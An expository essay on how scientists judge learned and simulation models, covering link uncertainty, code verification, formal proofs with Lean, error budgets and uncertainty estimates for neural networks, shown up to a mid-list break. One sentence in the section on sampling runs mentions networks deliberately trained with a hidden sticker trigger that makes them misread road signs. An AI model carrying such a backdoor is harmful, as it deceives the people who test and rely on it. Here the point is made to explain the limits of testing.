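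The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained it in 2018 on pictures of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also acknowledged that many of the features the network used came from grooming and from how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Other research also counts against the theory. Although the network predicts well, nobody has learned from it what causes sexual orientation.

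All three networks are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain why people learn more from some than from others. Sullivan attributes the difference to link uncertainty.

### Does nobody need to know what the network computes?

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this comparison supports her claim that evidence for the link matters, but not her claim that understanding the network is unimportant. Opacity was the same in all three cases, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the network were less opaque.

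They also reject the comparison with factorials. Anyone can say what a factorial is without looking at a program, but nobody can do the same for a network that reads handwritten digits. A grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, allows 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures, or about 10²³⁶. The standard data set contains the right answer for 70,000 of them. Schelling, by contrast, chose his rule himself and could reason about what it would do. Saliency maps offer limited help because each shows only how small changes to one picture would affect the output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used saliency methods failed basic tests of whether their maps depend on the network's weights and training data.

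How much of Sullivan's claim holds depends on what "understanding" means. Räz and Beisbart grant that people gain some understanding of a subject when they learn which things in it are correlated, and that networks are good for this. They deny that this is explanatory understanding, which means knowing why something happens. Sullivan had said that Deep Patient at least explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. Räz and Beisbart answer that this doesn't explain how anyone could come to have schizophrenia. They add that Sullivan separates two things that usually change together, our understanding of a network and our knowledge of its link to the subject. A researcher who discovers that the wolf detector relies on snow has learned something about both the network and its link to wolves.

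In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart works out what explanatory understanding would require, using weather forecasts as an example. A person needs an explanation that is roughly correct, needs good grounds for accepting it, and must be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the morning had been drier. An explanation is an argument that includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. A network's forecast can be laid out as an argument too:

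- This morning the atmosphere had these temperatures, pressures and winds.
- The later state of the atmosphere depends on the earlier one in the way the network computes.
- So there will be a thunderstorm tonight.

A long record of good forecasts can justify the second line, but that line doesn't name any law or cause. In a simulation, the equations of fluid motion take its place, and scientists use the same equations to explain completely different systems. The network may contain those laws in a form that is hard to recognize, but someone who knows only how to train and run it can't tell whether it does.

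The best candidate for an exception is a network that Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained in 2023 on the orbits of the planets. They extracted a formula from it that matched Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart describes the case as "explanation in, explanation out," because they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network's design.

### What the model is about

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech challenge Sullivan on what counts as a mere implementation detail. The ink color of a subway map doesn't matter, but which stations its lines join matters a great deal, and some of what happens inside a network may be more like the lines than the ink. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan replies that no detail is irrelevant in itself, because relevance depends on what we are trying to understand. Even the programming language matters to someone studying how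 the program behaves in use. It doesn't matter to someone studying a disease, but the features the network relies on may. This concedes a good deal to her critics, although she still thinks that people generally know enough about those features and lack outside evidence instead.

Tamir and Shech also point out that a link can fail in two ways. There may be no good evidence that the model's results hold in the world, or the data may represent something other than what the researchers meant to study. Sullivan agrees and gives an example of the second. Medical researchers trained a network to estimate the risk that a patient with pneumonia would die, and it classified patients with asthma as low risk. The classification was accurate because the treatment hospitals were already giving those patients kept their risk low. But the researchers also wanted help planning treatment, and for that the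 result was misleading.

Their most general suggestion is that a learned model represents only relations among features in its data, so nobody should expect a causal explanation from it. Sullivan answers that scientists use those relations to form hypotheses about what causes what, which further research then supports or refutes. The resulting explanation comes from the model together with the outside evidence. This reply also somewhat weakens Beisbart's analysis, which concerns whether the network itself contains an explanation. But it makes Sullivan's claim more modest than it first appeared, since most of the explanation now comes from the outside research.

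### How a network learns and what it has learned

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge thinks Sullivan's account doesn't go far enough, because networks are opaque in a way that simulations are not. People can't follow every step of either, but they may also not know what information a network has extracted from the data. According to Boge, the builders of a simulation don't have this problem because they wrote the relevant quantities into the program themselves.

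A 2018 experiment in particle physics shows that researchers can investigate what a network has learned without following how it works. Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek trained networks to pick out simulated collisions that produced a new particle. They removed information about one physical quantity from the data and checked whether the network could still identify those collisions. In one version, it failed when they removed the particle's mass, so it must have been inferring the mass from other measurements, as physicists do. Other researchers have done the reverse, tracking how a network's layers change during training without considering what the data represented.

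Chang and his colleagues knew which quantity to remove because they had simulated the particle. Boge worries about discoveries for which nobody has the right concept yet. Physicists might train a network without labels, find that it singles out a small group of strange collisions, and have no idea what to look for in them. Boge notes that researchers have determined about 300,000 protein structures by experiment, while AI has predicted more than 200 million. Here too, the predictions don't explain why a protein folds the way it does.

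### A formula without a mechanism

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan is wrong to compare learned models with Schelling's toy model. Schelling specified a mechanism but had no evidence that it operated in real cities. A learned model is grounded in observations from the start and shows that some quantities carry information about others, but people don't know which causal mechanism makes them do so. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty and thinks that it, rather than link uncertainty, is the real obstacle to understanding. She concludes that Sullivan overstates how much learned models explain, and so leads people to expect too much of them. In her view, they belong with phenomenological models, which describe regularities in observations without identifying what produces them.

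The Rydberg formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen is a standard example of a phenomenological model:

1/λ = R (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here λ is the wavelength of a line, R is a constant of about 10.97 million per metre, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger. If n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 3, the bracket is 5/36 and the wavelength is about 656 nanometres, which is hydrogen's red line. Changing the 3 to a 4 gives the blue-green line at about 486 nanometres. Anyone with a spectroscope could confirm these values, so there was little doubt that the formula applied to real hydrogen, but nobody knew why it involved whole numbers.

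Bohr's theory added a mechanism to a formula that was already accurate. He proposed that the numbers in the formula label energy levels, and that an atom emits light when its electron drops from a higher level to a lower one. According to *Mutually Supporting Evidence in Atomic Spectra*, this also explained a puzzling rule found by the physicist Walther Ritz, that the frequencies of certain pairs of lines add up to the frequency of a third. An electron that drops from level 3 to level 2 and then to level 1 gives off the same total energy as one that goes from 3 to 1 directly.

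Termine and colleagues also compare learned models to phenomenological ones, to support their view that engineers can build learned models without knowing the field. But the comparison is limited. The Rydberg formula fits on one line, and a reader who sees its whole numbers will naturally wonder where they come from. Nobody can read the weights of AIFS that way. Scientists have to know what a regularity is before they can look for the mechanism behind it, and with a large network they may not know.

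More data of the same kind may not reveal the mechanism either. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when researchers have many proxies for the variables they care about, many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same relationships wherever there are data. Neither accurate prediction nor a coherent story then shows that a mechanism is the right one. McCormick considers this problem especially dangerous with large language models, which scientists increasingly use to propose mechanisms.

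Jensen's diagnosis fits protein structures well. Biologists can check a predicted structure by experiment, but they still lack an account of the folding. The diagnosis fits the photographs from dating websites less well. The network found a real regularity in them, but it largely concerned make-up and hairstyles, while the researchers' theory was about the shape of the face. That looks like a missing link in Sullivan's sense, so a learned model can apparently have either problem or both.

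### Reliable models that explain nothing, and the reverse

People can decide whether to take an umbrella without understanding why it will rain. AIFS, a learned model, forecast the weather of 2023 better than the physics-based IFS on several measures, although nobody could read an explanation of that weather from its weights. Similarly, the Rydberg formula reliably predicted the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines before Bohr explained why it worked.

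A model can also explain well and predict badly. Phillips's simulation helped to explain the westerlies, but it was no use for forecasting because it didn't start from any actual day's weather. Schelling's model shows how mild preferences can divide a city, but a council couldn't use it to predict which streets will change next year.

So a missing explanation is not in itself a reason to distrust a prediction, but it becomes one when people act on the prediction in a way that interferes with whatever made it accurate. The pneumonia network was right about asthma patients as long as hospitals kept treating them as before. A hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would have removed the treatment that kept the scores accurate. A held-out test on records from the same hospitals couldn't have exposed this danger, because the patients in those records had received the treatment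 too, but a doctor who knew why the scores were low would have seen it.

### When the stakes are high

Inductive risk is the possibility of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Many philosophers argue that the more harm an error would do, the more evidence we should demand. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis would do nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, accepting it has the lower expected harm only if the hypothesis is more than 90% likely to be true. If the two errors would do equal harm, the threshold is 50%.

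Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, applies this to when we should accept that a network explains something. When the stakes are higher, researchers need more outside evidence that the relations the network has found hold in the world. They also need to be more certain about what the network is doing, so that they don't credit it with a pattern it never used. She thinks the network that predicts sexual orientation has to meet a much higher standard on both counts than one that reads handwritten digits. People have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination throughout the world. The researchers had to look at saliency maps to find out how heavily the network relied on superficial features. This brings Sullivan closer to Räz and Beisbart, because she now accepts that people sometimes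 have to look inside the model.

The stakes also affect which data are good enough. Emma Pierson and colleagues examined records of US police stops for racial bias. Officers had recorded each driver's race as they perceived it, and the researchers suggested that a third party judging from licence photographs might make fewer errors. If a model trained on such records wrongly indicated no bias, governments might fail to address the bias that existed.

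Sullivan restricts her argument to explanation and leaves open whether people need as much transparency when they merely use a model. That restriction seems right. A mistaken storm warning can lead to deaths, but forecasters can score a network on many storms, and a good record is better evidence that the next warning will be right than a plausible account of how the network works. The case for demanding an explanation is much stronger when errors do serious harm and the record can't show whether to trust the model. The record may fall short because acting on the model changes the process it learned from, as with the asthma patients, or because the outcome will come too late for anyone to correct a mistake, as with the climate of 2100. For high-stakes decisions, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends using a model simple enough for people to interpret, if one exists that predicts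 about as well.

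## Checking a program when there are no equations to check it against

A mistake in the code can spoil a model however good its theory is. A plus sign typed as a minus may crash a simulation, or it may make the forecasts slightly too warm but still plausible. Engineers call the search for such mistakes code verification, and the obvious method is to compare the output with an exact solution of the equations. But exact solutions of complicated equations are rare, and Roy points out in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* that the known ones often leave out the difficult parts. For example, when a fluid fills a narrow gap between two plates and one plate slides, the fluid's speed rises in a straight line from the still plate to the moving one. The equations multiply the viscosity by the curvature of that line, which is zero, so a program could use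 the wrong viscosity and still get the right answer.

### Choosing the answer first

The method of manufactured solutions gets round this by working backwards. The engineer picks a formula for the answer, then changes the problem so that the formula solves it exactly. Take the earlier equation for heat carried along a line by the wind, and add a source term S, which stands for heating or cooling at each point:

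∂T/∂t + u ∂T/∂x = S

Suppose we want the answer to be T = e⁻ᵗ sin x. Differentiating it gives −e⁻ᵗ sin x for the first term and u e⁻ᵗ cos x for the second, so we need

S = e⁻ᵗ (u cos x − sin x)

If we give the program this S and take the starting and boundary temperatures from the formula, it should reproduce e⁻ᵗ sin x. The test only concerns the mathematics, so it doesn't matter that no real weather behaves like this. Roy recommends sines and exponentials because they are smooth, and advises engineers to make sure no derivative vanishes, so that every term in the equations gets tested.

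The program's answer will still be slightly off, because a grid only approximates the equations. So the engineer runs it on a coarse grid and a fine one. For a method of order p, the error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing raised to the power p, once the grid is fine enough. If e₁ is the error on the coarse grid, e₂ the error on the fine grid, and r the ratio of the two spacings, then

p = ln(e₁/e₂) / ln r

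Suppose the error is 0.04 on the coarse grid and 0.01 on the fine grid, which has half the spacing, so r is 2. Then p is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, and a program that uses a second-order method passes. If the error on the fine grid were 0.02, p would be 1. The program would still pass a check that the error shrinks, but the error would be shrinking too slowly for a second-order method, so there would probably be a mistake somewhere. This is why Roy ranks the order test as stricter than checking that the error shrinks, judging whether it is small, or asking an expert whether the results look right.

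Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, report that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It won't find a mistake that only slows the program down, or one in a part of the code that the test never runs. A correct program can fail the test if the grid is too coarse or the solution isn't smooth. Rounding errors can also spoil the result, and Roy wants them at least 100 times smaller than the error from the grid, which here means below 0.0001. The need for smoothness is a serious limitation for weather simulations. Many cloud schemes switch on abruptly when the air crosses a threshold, so the equations of motion are easier to test this way than the cloud schemes are.

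### No rate to compare with

We can test part of the code behind a learned model in the same way. The training program computes derivatives of the loss, which have exact values. In the toy model with one weight, the derivative was −16 when w was 1. We can estimate it by raising w by 0.1 and dividing the change in the loss by 0.1, which gives −15.6. With a step of 0.05 we get −15.8. The error halves when the step halves, as it should for a first-order estimate. This shows that the program computes derivatives correctly, but not whether training will end with good weights.

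*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why the order test rarely works for the trained network itself. First, mathematicians don't know how fast the error of most networks should fall. Second, there is no standard way to refine a network. Engineers can refine a grid by halving its spacing, but a network can be made wider or deeper as the data grow, and no general rule sets how much to increase each. Third, training may stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere. The error may then not fall when engineers add data, even if the code is correct.

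A bug can easily go unnoticed in these conditions. Suppose a bug gave AIFS the present state of the atmosphere twice, instead of the present state and the one from six hours earlier. Training would run without an error message, and the network would produce realistic weather maps. The forecasts would be worse, because the network would have no direct information about how the weather was moving, but nobody could say how good they should have been. Training would also adjust the weights to make the best use of the remaining input, which would reduce the loss in accuracy and make the bug harder to notice.

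Some learned models are easier to verify. Jakeman and colleagues mention Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function from the values at nearby points and have enough theory behind them for a convergence test. They also discuss a network that imitates a simulation of an ice sheet. Its builders can run the simulation on a new case and compare the result with the network's output, whereas users of AIFS have to wait for the actual weather before they can check a forecast.

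### Tests that need no theory

For other networks, Jakeman and colleagues recommend several substitutes. Engineers can begin by training the network on a made-up problem whose answer they know, then testing it on fresh examples. A suitable problem would catch the bug that supplies the same state twice. Let each example be an object that moves along a line at its own constant speed. If it was at 3 km six hours ago and is at 5 km now, it will be at 7 km in another six hours. In general,

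next position = 2 × present position − previous position

A network that receives both positions can learn this rule almost perfectly. If it receives the present position twice, its error will stay large however long it trains, because objects at the same place may be moving at different speeds. Made-up problems are good for finding faults that make an easy task impossible, but less useful for finding faults that only matter with data as complicated as real weather, such as a mistake in how the program treats the poles.

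Engineers can also generate data from a network with random weights and train a second network of the same design to reproduce its outputs. The second network can represent the first exactly, so a large error must come from too few examples, poor optimisation or a bug, not from a network that is too small. Jakeman and colleagues suggest comparing either the recovered weights or the predictions with the true ones. Comparing predictions is safer, since many sets of weights can compute the same function.

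Another check is to repeat the training with different samples of the data and different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Suppose four runs end with errors near 0.02 and a fifth ends with 0.05. The fifth probably stopped at a poor local optimum, and a team that trained only once might have ended up with it. But repetition can't expose a bug that affects every run. If a bug gave AIFS the same state twice, all five versions would agree and be worse than necessary. Repetition is also slow, since ten repeats of AIFS's three-day training would take a month.

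Jakeman and colleagues want engineers to measure and report a rate of convergence even where theory doesn't supply one. If the error falls from 0.04 with 10,000 examples to 0.02 with 40,000, the formula for p, with r equal to 4, gives 0.5. Errors due to random sampling typically shrink at this rate, as the margin of error in an opinion poll does, so more data will probably keep helping. If the error had stayed at 0.04, the network might have been too small, the data too noisy, the optimisation stuck or the code wrong, and the measurement wouldn't show which. This is a much weaker test than the order test for simulations, in which a program fails if its measured rate doesn't match the one mathematicians worked out in advance.

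According to Jakeman and colleagues, most people who verify a trained network currently only measure its error on held-out data. They consider this insufficient because it doesn't show how the error depends on the amount of data or the complexity of the model. The measured error is also misleading if test examples have leaked into the training data.

### Can a sample of runs show how often a program fails?

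Tests like these cover a sample of cases, and engineers hope that the rest are similar. Symons and Horner (2016), in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, argue that nobody is justified in assuming this about software in general. A scientist can measure a thermometer's accuracy by taking perhaps a hundred readings and working out how the errors are distributed. This relies on the errors following some probability distribution, and software errors may not. Someone could, perhaps by accident, add a few lines to a well-behaved program that cause errors with no such distribution. A finite sample of runs might never reach those errors, and the statistics would then be wrong without any sign of a problem.

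Symons and Horner say the only other known way to find the distribution is to test every path through the program. Each if-then statement can double the number of paths. A program of 1,000 lines with one such statement every ten lines has about 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or 10³⁰. At one path per second, testing them all would take trillions of times the age of the universe. Large scientific simulations are longer still, at around 100,000 lines.

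In soak testing, engineers run a program for a long time and record how often it fails. Symons and Horner (2019) argue in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that even a long run covers a tiny fraction of the program's paths. In their view, the resulting statistics describe the behaviour people happened to observe, and we can't infer from them how errors are distributed in the software.

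Tests may not cover every path through a program, but users rarely need them to. Users need to know how often the program will fail in their intended use, which they can estimate by drawing test cases at random from the same population as the later ones. If a program failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 random cases without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 successes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, no matter how many paths there are. Untested paths matter more when a very rare failure would be disastrous, or when people use the program in new conditions that send it down those paths.

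Symons and Horner's argument applies to learned weights in much the same way. AIFS performs nearly the same operations for every input, so its code has few paths in their sense. But many networks contain units that replace a negative sum with zero, like those in the "exclusive or" network, and each of these units acts as an if-then statement. With 300 of them there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, which is also too many to test.

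The output of such a network changes continuously with its inputs, so testing one input gives some evidence about its close neighbours, an advantage over ordinary programs, where a branch can lead to completely unrelated instructions. The evidence may be weak, since researchers have found tiny changes to photographs that make a network misclassify them. Networks can also contain exceptions as well hidden as the stray lines in Symons and Horner's argument. Researchers have deliberately trained networks to read road signs correctly unless the sign has a small sticker on it, and no number of test photographs without stickers would reveal the exception.

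### Proving something about every input

Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a property holds for every input in a stated range. We can do this by hand for the first "exclusive or" network, in which h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose the inputs should be 1 and 0, but each may be off by up to 0.1, and we want to prove that y stays above 0.5. The sum of the inputs lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If it is at most 1, then h₂ is zero and y equals the sum, so y is at least 0.8. If it is more than 1, then y equals 2 minus the sum, which is also at least 0.8. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, so y stays above 0.5 for every one of them.

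Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so verification tools need shortcuts. One is to work out a range for each unit separately. Here h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.2, so y must be at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. This takes little computing, but it fails to prove that y stays above 0.5, because it ignores that h₂ is positive only when h₁ is above 1. A tool that relies on such shortcuts may therefore fail to certify some true properties, but every property it does certify is true.

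In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used formal verification to check networks designed for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units of the kind described above. One property they checked was that, within certain distances and speeds, a network always advises a manoeuvre when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but they have mostly proved that very small changes to a particular picture won't alter the answer.

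Even with unlimited computing power, people would need to know what to prove. Symons and Horner define verification as determining whether a program satisfies a specification, and an error as a failure to satisfy it. Katz's team could write a specification in terms of distance, speed and direction, but nobody can define a picture of a dog in terms of pixels. Proving that small changes to a picture don't alter the network's answer is a poor substitute, since a network that called every picture a dog would pass that test.

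A partial specification can still be useful. For example, the final layer of AIFS prevents negative rainfall forecasts. But a specification of a correct forecast would have to include tomorrow's weather. It is even harder to specify what a general-purpose AI system should say when someone asks for advice.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

People can check some answers without knowing anything about the model that produced them. Anyone can confirm by multiplication that 8,633 is 89 times 97, even if the factors came from a lucky guess. Mathematical proofs can also be checked this way. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems write proofs as a series of very basic steps that a computer checks mechanically.

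Models built by OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and says, roughly, that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October 2026 and had a Lean version the next day. Both are public, so a mathematician who distrusts the model can run the Lean check without knowing anything about the model's weights or training data.

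The checker is a program too, which Symons and Horner had raised as a problem for formal methods in general. If a second program checks the first, something has to check the second. They thought the chain could end only with a program small enough to test completely, and they doubted that one would be available. Lean's designers limited the problem by having a small core, the kernel, do the checking. Testing every path through the kernel isn't feasible, but experts can read it, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* mentions that an independent kernel can recheck a proof.

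With this arrangement, the length of a proof hardly matters. In September 2026, AI agents at Anthropic, another AI company, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code in 11 days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result. Mechanical checking can also be stricter than human reading. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

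Lean checks that a proof proves the theorem as written, but people still have to check that the written theorem is the one mathematicians care about. If a careless definition of "wave" covered only perfectly still water, Lean would accept a proof about still water without any warning. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the 372 problems in an earlier OpenAI release came with a complete Lean certificate, which left people to compare the formal statements with the original problems. A certificate may also cover only part of a paper. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which have the same topology as the ordinary one but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that one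 such sphere exists, while the papers go on to infinitely many.

A correct proof doesn't guarantee that anyone understands why the theorem is true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

Lean can't check whether a theorem's assumptions hold in the physical world either. Another OpenAI model proved in 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for moving fluids, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed at a point. Scientific American reports that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. It also reports that infinite speed is impossible in nature. The theorem is about the equations, and working out what follows for real air takes physics. A forecast from AIFS is about the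 air itself, so no proof can certify it. If it predicts rain in Paris on Thursday, meteorologists have to wait until Thursday to check.

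## Error budgets in simulation and uncertainty estimates for neural networks

Forecasters can estimate how far off tomorrow's forecast is likely to be, even though nobody can prove it correct. For simulations, engineers do this with an error budget, which estimates how much each source of error contributes to the total. The usual sources are discretisation (the grid and the time step), inexact inputs such as the starting state, uncertain parameters, and model form, which is the gap between the exact solution of the equations and what really happens. The budget also helps engineers decide which errors to reduce first. If most of the error comes from poorly measured inputs, a finer grid adds computing time but barely reduces the total error.

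### Estimating the error from the grid

The order test for code relies on an exact solution that the engineer chose in advance. Real applications have no known exact solution, so engineers use Richardson extrapolation. They run the program on three successively finer grids and use the changes between the results to estimate the value they are converging to.

Suppose a program computes how much of the air's pressure an engine inlet preserves. It gives 0.9600 on a coarse grid, 0.9900 with half the spacing, and 0.9975 with half the spacing again. The results changed by 0.0300 and then by 0.0075, so the observed order of accuracy is

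p = ln(0.0300 / 0.0075) / ln 2 = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2

At order 2, every further halving would produce a quarter of the previous change. Those remaining changes add up to a third of the last one, so with an infinitely fine grid the result would be

0.9975 + 0.0075 / (2² − 1) = 1.0000

The finest grid is therefore off by about 0.0025.

*Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on NASA's website, includes an inlet calculation that gives 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on three successively finer grids. The observed order of convergence is 1.79, although the method's theoretical order is 2, and the extrapolated value is 0.97130. Engineers allow for such deviations by multiplying the estimated error by a safety factor, 1.25 for three grids and 3 for two. Here that gives an error band of about 0.001. The extrapolation is invalid close to a shock wave, where the pressure jumps.

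### Adding up the shares

*Introduction to VVUQ* (2026), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives a complete error budget for a simple case. A simulation that includes gravity and air resistance predicts how far a 200-gram ball will fly if a machine launches it at 50 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees.

Richardson extrapolation over several time steps gives a numerical uncertainty of 2.78 m. To find the combined effect of parameters and inputs, which share one entry in the error budget, the engineers run the simulation 10,000 times with random values for the air density, drag coefficient, launch speed and angle, each drawn from its plausible range. The resulting distances have a standard deviation of 5.89 m. Ten real launches vary by 2.01 m, which the engineers use as the measurement uncertainty.

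The standard rule combines the three as a root sum of squares:

u = √(2.78² + 5.89² + 2.01²) ≈ 6.8 m

Adding the three errors directly would give 10.7 m, which would be right only if they were always in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, and adding their squares accounts for this.

The engineers then compare u with the gap between simulation and experiment. The simulated ball flies 86.61 m on average and the real one 80.26 m, a gap of 6.35 m. Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, set out how ASME's standard uses these numbers. The error due to model form should lie in an interval centred on the gap and extending u to either side, which here runs from about −0.5 m to 13.2 m. Zero is inside the interval, so the physics could be fine and the whole gap could come from the other sources. (With u as a standard deviation, the interval should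 contain the true value roughly two times in three. Doubling its width raises that to about 95%.)

The less precise the simulation and the measurements, the larger u is, and the easier it is for a model to pass this comparison. A gap smaller than u means only that the experiment couldn't reveal a fault of that size. ASME therefore adds the gap to u when judging whether to use the model, which gives about 13 m, well above a requirement of 7 m. The recommended remedy is to determine the drag coefficient more precisely until the input share falls below 3 m, and to shorten the time step until the numerical share falls below 1 m. That would reduce u to about 3.7 m. But if the gap stayed at 6.35 m, the total would still be 10.1 m, and the engineers would have to look for missing physics, such as wind or the ball's spin.

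### The entry that simulations estimate badly

Model-form error is the hardest part of the budget to estimate, because engineers find it by comparing the simulation with an experiment, and the result applies only to that experiment's conditions. Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus (2025), in *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors*, show one way to extend the result to other conditions. They simulated the air flow around a wing section at nine angles. They fitted a curve to the model's errors at six of the angles, used it to estimate the errors at the other three, and compared these estimates with the experimental data. This is reasonable for angles between tested ones if the error changes smoothly, but it gives much less assurance about an angle at which the flow behaves differently. Pereira and colleagues point out that climate prediction often has no reference experiment.

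They also collected published simulations of flow past a cylinder, a standard test case. For a single flow condition, the computed drag coefficients ranged from 0.6 to 1.8. Simulations that calculated more of the turbulence directly didn't agree any better. One difficulty is that many turbulence models include the grid spacing in their equations. Refining the grid therefore changes both the model and the numerical error, and an engineer can't tell which of them changed the result. Pereira and colleagues avoid this by fixing how much turbulence the model resolves while they refine the grid, then varying it separately. Few atmospheric simulations allow this separation, because their cloud schemes also depend on the size of the grid cells.

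### What training adds to the budget

Learned models have all these sources of error and two more, according to Jakeman and colleagues. Sampling error arises because the training examples are finite in number and often noisy. Optimisation error arises when training stops at a poor local optimum. Fitting a straight line to data has no optimisation error because the best line can be computed exactly, but nobody can do this for a large neural network.

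Each source's share of a network's error is hard to measure because engineers can't vary one source while holding the others fixed. Suppose they double the training data, widen the network to make use of them, and see the error fall from 0.05 to 0.04. The extra data may have reduced the sampling error, the wider network may represent a better function, or this training run may have been luckier than the last. Changing only the data doesn't separate these causes, because training then follows a different path and may end at a better or worse optimum. Richardson extrapolation doesn't help either, because a network has no equivalent of grid spacing.

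Errors in the training data further complicate the error budget. For example, ERA5's vertical winds are inaccurate, but a network that reproduced them would still score well when tested against ERA5. Jakeman and colleagues report some progress in estimating model-form error for hybrids that keep trusted equations, but no reliable method for purely learned models. Most researchers therefore skip the error budget and estimate the total uncertainty directly.

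### Ensembles

Weather services have long done something similar for simulations. Two of them began running ensembles operationally in 1992, as Kocsis and Baran recount in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). ECMWF runs its simulation 50 times from slightly different starting states. If the runs diverge quickly, the weather is hard to predict that day.

Forecasters measure how much the runs diverge by their standard deviation, called the spread. Five runs that predict 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22 degrees have a mean of 18 and a spread of 3.2. One day's weather can't show whether that spread was right, but over many days the typical error of the mean should match the typical spread, apart from a small correction for the number of runs. A spread-to-error ratio below 1 therefore indicates overconfidence, and a ratio above 1 means the runs differ more than they should.

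Engineers can build an ensemble of neural networks by repeating the training with different random seeds and samples of the data. The networks tend to disagree where the training data don't determine the answer. Their disagreement reflects some of the sampling and optimisation error, but none of the mistakes that all the networks share.

It is cheaper to train one network and vary its starting state, as forecasters do with a simulation. But Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, note that networks trained on squared error give too little spread when used this way. For its learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS, ECMWF therefore changed the loss function to one based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

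CRPS = average distance from the runs to the outcome − ½ × average distance between runs

The second average covers all pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. Lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome is 18 degrees. Two runs that both predict 16 score 2 − 0 = 2, runs of 16 and 20 score 2 − 1 = 1, and runs of 10 and 26 score 8 − 4 = 4. Training therefore penalises runs that agree on a wrong value, as well as runs that are more spread out than they need to be.

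GenCast, a learned ensemble from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the current weather, until a plausible future weather map remains. Each new sample of noise produces a different map.

### Bayesian approximations

The Bayesian approach gives every setting of the weights a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. In the earlier toy model, y = wx, the one example is x = 2 and y = 6. Suppose the measurement of y has a standard error of 0.5 and we have no prior opinion about w. Then w is 3 ± 0.25. The prediction at x = 2 is 6 ± 0.5, and at x = 10 it is 30 ± 2.5. The uncertainty grows with distance from the data, as it should. But the calculation assumes that y is proportional to x. If the true relation is curved, the prediction at x = 10 could be wrong by far more than 2.5.

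Nobody can do this calculation exactly for millions of weights. A popular shortcut is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's parts, makes a prediction, and repeats this with new random selections. The spread of the predictions serves as an estimate of the uncertainty about the weights.

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, used dropout in Aardvark Weather, a network that forecasts directly from raw observations. They tried three dropout rates and chose 5%, which gave the most accurate mean and the best match between spread and error. They acknowledge that a fixed rate can't respond to the amount of training data. In the toy model, a hundred examples like the first would shrink the uncertainty about w tenfold, to 0.025, but the dropout rate would stay at 5%. The method may still produce useful spreads,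 but largely through tuning.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a range with a guaranteed success rate, without looking inside the model. Suppose we want ranges that contain the actual temperature 90% of the time:

1. Keep 99 cases back from training, and run the finished model on them.
2. For each case, compute a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual temperature.
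3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 2.3 degrees.
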